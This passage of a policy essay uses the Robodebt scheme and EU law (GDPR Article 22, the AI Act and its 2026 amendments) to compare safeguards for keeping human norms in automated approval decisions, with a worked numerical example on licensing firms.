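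Several inquiries and numerous first-level tribunal decisions against income averaging failed to stop the Robodebt scheme, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each tribunal decision settled only one person's case. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's bank regulator, APRA, records that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. But the government continued it until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging income. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year.

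Elections did less to stop Robodebt. The government responsible for it won the election of May 2019, more than two years after criticism became widespread. The opposition Labor Party promised a royal commission before the 2022 election and set one up after winning, according to The New Daily (2023), but by then the scheme had been over for more than two years. Consumer choice didn't help, since recipients had no other welfare agency to turn to.

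Over those four-plus years, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The news agency AAP reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. A settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020. The Conversation credits community activism, investigative journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid with eventually winning the victims a remedy.

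The reply is therefore partly right. Human institutions above the program did correct it, and a single announcement ended the use of averaging as the sole basis for a debt nationwide. But the correction came about three years after the fault became public knowledge. The case also doesn't show that human staff are enough, because people designed the scheme, and AAP reports that the commission heard evidence that officials ignored serious questions about its legality. The government has since created thousands of permanent public service jobs, which it describes as putting the "human" back into human services, but more staff will help only if their superiors listen to them.

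An error might be corrected faster when a program wrongly refuses a company, since a large company can hire lawyers and go to court within weeks. Correction could be much slower when a program wrongly approves a firm, because that firm has no reason to complain. Robodebt's victims received a demand for money that many of them knew they didn't owe. Workers at a dangerous building site get no such notice, and may never learn that a program approved their employer.

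## Ways to keep human norms in automated decisions

Lawmakers have mostly tried to keep people involved in automated decisions by giving rights to the person the decision is about. A refused borrower has a strong reason to use such a right, but a firm that is approved while mistreating its workers has none. Safeguards therefore differ in whether they can correct wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals. They also differ in cost.

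### Rights to human review

The best-known right against automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions, with exceptions such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. A lender that relies on either exception must still let the applicant ask for a person to intervene.

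The European Commission has proposed loosening the ban. Under the proposal, a company could justify automation simply because its business model depended on it, according to *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Article 22 therefore still applies as written.

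The GDPR doesn't help a company refused by an automated decision, because it protects only human beings ("natural persons"). A sole trader can generally rely on it, since she and her business are legally the same person, but a limited company can't, even if it has only two employees.

The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap. It requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that score the creditworthiness of natural persons. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that assesses only companies, from data such as balance sheets, isn't high-risk. This holds even if an owner personally backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The draft counts sole traders as natural persons but excludes systems that score the owner of an unincorporated business from business data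 alone. A self-employed plumber's protection may therefore depend on whether the lender also looks at her household finances.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include the licensing of firms either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, mentions tools that score applications for public permits and licences only as an example of other AI systems whose biases can do harm. It allows agencies that use these tools to process sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary, to find and correct such biases, but it doesn't require a person to review the decisions.

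The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which will now apply to credit scoring of individuals from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A credit model already on the market by December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, puts the delay for credit scoring at 16 months and attributes it to missing technical standards and testing bodies.

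Article 86 of the AI Act also provides a right to an explanation. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it entitles an affected person to learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to get a new decision by a human. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* dates the right from 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation postponed only the chapter on high-risk systems, so the right appears to exist already. It may be hard to use before December 2027 because it depends on that chapter's classification rules.

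Firms have some protection. One that loses a licence can usually appeal to a tribunal, and the EU's platform-to-business regulation requires online platforms to give reasons when they suspend a seller. But that regulation doesn't cover banks, and a company turned down by a bank's automated system will often have no one to appeal to. The member states also support repealing parts of the regulation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

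A legislature could give firms the right to a human decision. In the worked example's third case, every firm has good documents, so the program approves 40 firms that respect the norm and 40 that don't, and refuses ten of each. If all 20 refused firms asked for a human decision, the human judges would, at their usual rates, approve eight of the firms that respect the norm and four of the others. The share of approved firms that respect the norm would rise from 50% to 52.2%. If only one refused firm in ten asked, it would reach 50.2%. The right would cost the agency little, because few firms would use it, but the 40 approved firms that don't respect the norm would keep their approval.

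### Human sign-off

Sign-off requires an official to accept each of the program's decisions, including approvals, before it takes effect. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents that rely on some form of human oversight. They include 23 laws and bills, such as a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions based on facial recognition. Green found that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but that the vast majority of research suggests they can't do so reliably.

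Green recounts research in which judges, police officers and other officials sometimes deferred to an algorithm when it was wrong and sometimes overrode it in ways that made the decision worse. Training officials to be more sceptical of software would therefore solve only the first problem.

Workload is one cause of deference. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as Hindi reports in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025). In the worked example, suppose an official signs all 100 decisions but has time to examine only five firms, chosen at random, as carefully as the human judges would. The respecting share is then 50.6%, almost the same as if nobody had signed anything.

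Human sign-off can weaken other safeguards. Article 22 of the GDPR bans only decisions that are solely automated, so a lender might avoid the ban by having a clerk confirm each one, which Green thinks invites rubber-stamping. The European Commission's draft rules out a similar workaround under the AI Act, since a provider can't make a high-risk system low-risk just by requiring a person to take part. Green also warns that oversight policies make faulty algorithms seem legitimate and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the official who signed.

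Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then win public approval before using it. In licensing, this could stop an agency from adopting a system that its inspectors would not have time to disagree with. The process would take months of work, and the public may care so little about how an agency licenses builders that most comments come from the builders. A bank has no electorate to consult, so its supervisor would have to review the evidence.

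Most of the studies behind Green's conclusion involve decisions about individuals, and all of them predate today's language models. A model that explains its recommendation in prose might make its mistakes easier to catch, but it might also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

### Random human decisions

An agency with few inspectors could use them better by choosing some applications at random and leaving those decisions entirely to people. The inspectors would visit each firm in the sample without seeing the program's assessment, so they could not defer to it.

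Suppose inspectors decide 20 of the 100 cases in this way. A respecting firm has an 80% chance of approval whoever judges it, so 40 of the 50 get in. For the other 50 firms, the chance falls to (0.8 × 80%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 72%, so 36 get in. Respecting firms make up 40/76, or 52.6%, of those approved, compared with 66.7% if people decided every case. The norm link is 0.02, a fifth of its value under fully human judgment, because people make a fifth of the decisions.

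Heavier penalties can restore the incentive to respect the norm. Suppose approval is worth £100,000 to a firm. With full human judgment, adopting the norm raises a firm's chance of approval by 40 percentage points, a gain worth £40,000. With the sample, the gain is eight points, or £8,000, so a firm won't adopt the norm if that means spending £20,000 on safety. If every refusal by an inspector also brought a fine of £400,000, adopting the norm would again be worth £40,000. If 20 of the 50 other firms then adopted it, the respecting share would reach 72.2%.

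However, the inspectors make mistakes. In a typical sample they refuse six firms that ignore the norm and two that respect it, so a quarter of the fines would go to firms that had respected the norm. The agency could fine only firms where an inspector had documented a violation, but it would then catch fewer guilty firms and need a larger fine to have the same effect. A small contractor might also go bankrupt before paying.

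The agency could also learn from the sample. The inspectors might report that injury records separate respecting firms from the others, and the program could then read those records instead of the documents. With the records assumed earlier, which are good for 90% of respecting firms and 10% of the others, the respecting share would rise to 64.0%. Retraining the program on the inspectors' verdicts wouldn't help if it still read only the documents, because both groups have the same documents.

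| Who decides in the worked example | Respecting firms approved | Other firms approved | Respecting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Program, with people examining 5 firms | 40 | 39 | 50.6% |
| Program, with people reconsidering every refusal | 48 | 44 | 52.2% |
| People decide a random 20% | 40 | 36 | 52.6% |
| People decide a random 50% | 40 | 30 | 57.1% |
| People decide a random 20%, and the program reads injury records | 38.4 | 21.6 | 64.0% |
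| People decide everything | 40 | 20 | 66.7% |

Twenty firms would be too few to reveal such a pattern with confidence. If an agency received 10,000 applications a year and people judged a random fifth of them, it would have 2,000 human verdicts to learn from. Unlike appeals, these would include firms that the program would have approved. Inspectors would also still see cases that the rules don't cover, though less often. If heat were making workers ill at 20 of 2,000 building sites, inspectors who visited a random fifth of the sites would find about four of the 20.

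At £500 each, 2,000 visits would cost £1 million a year, compared with £5 million to visit every firm. The main objection is that two equally careless firms could be treated differently by luck. But every firm faces the same odds before the draw, and taxpayers already accept something similar with random audits. A private buyer may have little reason to pay for visits, since safer conditions at a supplier's factory earn it nothing directly. Outside government, a regulator would probably have to require the random visits.

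### Judging what happens to people

Injury records improve the result because they show what happened to workers, not just what the firm's safety manual says it does. A regulator could extend this to other norms by judging firms on unpaid wages, customers' complaints or pollution measured downstream. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, recall that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all seemed upstanding until their misconduct became public. Volkswagen's diesel cars did well in official laboratory tests because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions. Measurements on the road revealed that the cars emitted more in normal driving.

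How well a regulator can judge firms by their outcomes depends heavily on the size of the firm. Suppose one worker in 100 suffers a serious injury each year at firms that respect a safety norm, and three in 100 at firms that don't. A regulator refuses any ten-person firm that had a serious injury that year. It will approve 90% of the firms that respect the norm but also 74% of those that don't, because most small firms get through a year without a serious injury even if they are careless. If the two groups start out equal in number, firms that respect the norm will make up only 55.1% of those approved.

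With 200 workers, a firm that respects the norm expects two injuries a year, and a careless firm expects six. If the regulator refused firms with more than three injuries, it would approve 86% of the respecting firms and 15% of the careless ones, so 85.4% of approved firms would respect the norm. That is far better than the human judges did in the worked example. For ten-person firms, the regulator could pool three years of records, which would raise the share of approved firms that respect the norm to 64.8%. But it would also refuse 26% of the small firms that respect the norm, so a visit may remain the better test for them.

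Outcome checks need data from hospitals, insurers and banks, so the regulator must pay to link records and protect the privacy of the people in them. The most serious objection to these checks is that they work only after someone has been hurt, which for a disease caused by dust could be 20 years after exposure. Firms can also improve their figures without protecting anyone, by discouraging reports or by giving the dangerous work to subcontractors. The regulator could count everyone injured on a site, whoever employs them, so that subcontracting does not hide injuries. It could also look for unreported injuries by telephoning a random selection of workers at home, although some will be too afraid of losing their jobs to answer honestly.

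### Unlike models and published criteria

Several models might catch errors that one would miss. Suppose three models each approve 80% of respecting firms and 40% of an equal number of other firms, make their mistakes independently, and decide by majority vote. Together they would approve 89.6% of the respecting firms and 35.2% of the others. Respecting firms would then make up 71.8% of those approved, compared with 66.7% under one model. If all three models always made the same mistakes, the share would stay at 66.7%.

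Adding models helps little if they all judge alike, and those that Pagan and colleagues tested ranked job candidates almost identically, even when competing companies had made them. Adding models also achieves nothing if they all read only documents and every firm has good documents. An agency would probably gain more by giving the models different evidence, such as insurance claims for one and wage payments for another.

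The agency could also send split votes to a person. With three independent models, this would happen in 60 of the 100 cases and use up most of the savings from automation. Three nearly identical models would hardly ever split, so people would review few cases. Running extra models costs much less than the human reviews they trigger.

Publishing the criteria lets people outside the agency see which norms are missing. A builders' union, for example, would notice if the criteria for a licence didn't mention heat. Firms also have to know that a norm counts before they can adopt it to win approval. The usual objection is that firms will learn what to fake. This is a better reason to choose criteria that are hard to fake than to keep them secret, because firms that apply often, or hire consultants who do, will work out secret criteria anyway.

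When an agency uses a language model to judge applications, the published criteria are only part of the approval rule. The model might, for example, prefer machine-written prose, which no agency would announce as a criterion. The agency would need to publish test results too, such as how the model scored pairs of applications that differed only in style. A vendor may resist this as a threat to its trade secrets, so the agency has the most leverage to require it before signing the contract.

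### Abiri's three principles

Abiri's three principles for making AI rule acceptable to the public deal with who writes the criteria, how people learn about them and how they can challenge a decision. They were meant for people whom AI systems govern, but they can be adapted to the approval of firms. (Abiri calls them integration, familiarity and contestation.)

Integration means adopting the rules through an institution that people already regard as entitled to make them. For a licensing agency, this would mean a statute or a formal rulemaking. For private bodies whose decisions affect the public, such as banks, it could mean an industry code supervised by a regulator. Abiri also wants scheduled amendments and a way for anyone to petition for a change and get a response. An inspector or a union worried about heat could then petition even if no approval had yet gone wrong.

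Without integration, a vendor can end up making policy. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants, which gave its developer, Northpointe, influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. Similarly, the company that trained a model may decide what "responsible contractor" means. Integration can put the right norm into the criteria, but it can't ensure that the automated judge detects which firms respect it. Integration is also slow, and a manufacturer with suppliers in 40 countries would have to decide which legislature's norms to apply.

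Familiarity requires more than publishing the criteria. Abiri asks for a short rulebook in plain language, a stable vocabulary, a log of changes and advance notice of important ones. If a buyer's software was about to give delivery times more weight, a supplier would then learn this before the update instead of discovering it when orders fell. Keeping these documents current takes staff, and Abiri warns that people dismiss them as theatre when they no longer match practice.

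Contestation requires an impartial review by people who can see the full record, within a short published deadline. It also requires remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual decision. Who can request a review matters most for keeping approvals tied to the norm. If only firms can, contestation has the same weakness as the right to human review, because approved firms that ignore the norm would never complain. If workers and neighbours can challenge an approval, those firms can be reviewed too. If such challenges removed a quarter of the approved firms that ignore the norm and no others, they would raise the share of approved firms that respect it by as much as having inspectors decide half of all applications. However, competitors might file false complaints, and workers would need protection against dismissal.

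An agency could follow all three principles and still approve firms based on documents that reveal nothing about their conduct. Abiri accepts that procedures can become mere ceremony, and cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang which found that legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made even online censorship seem more legitimate to respondents in China. Stone and Mittelstadt go further, arguing that public acceptance is at best a rough guide to whether power is justified. They expect it to be an especially poor guide for automated systems, which seem objective, are often proprietary, and become so familiar that people stop questioning them.

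They still think public belief is worth studying because it can force organizations to change, and they mention the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple. Those campaigns depended on people finding out how the workers lived. If an agency published its criteria along with the injuries and unpaid wages at the firms it had approved, the public could judge the results as well as the procedure.
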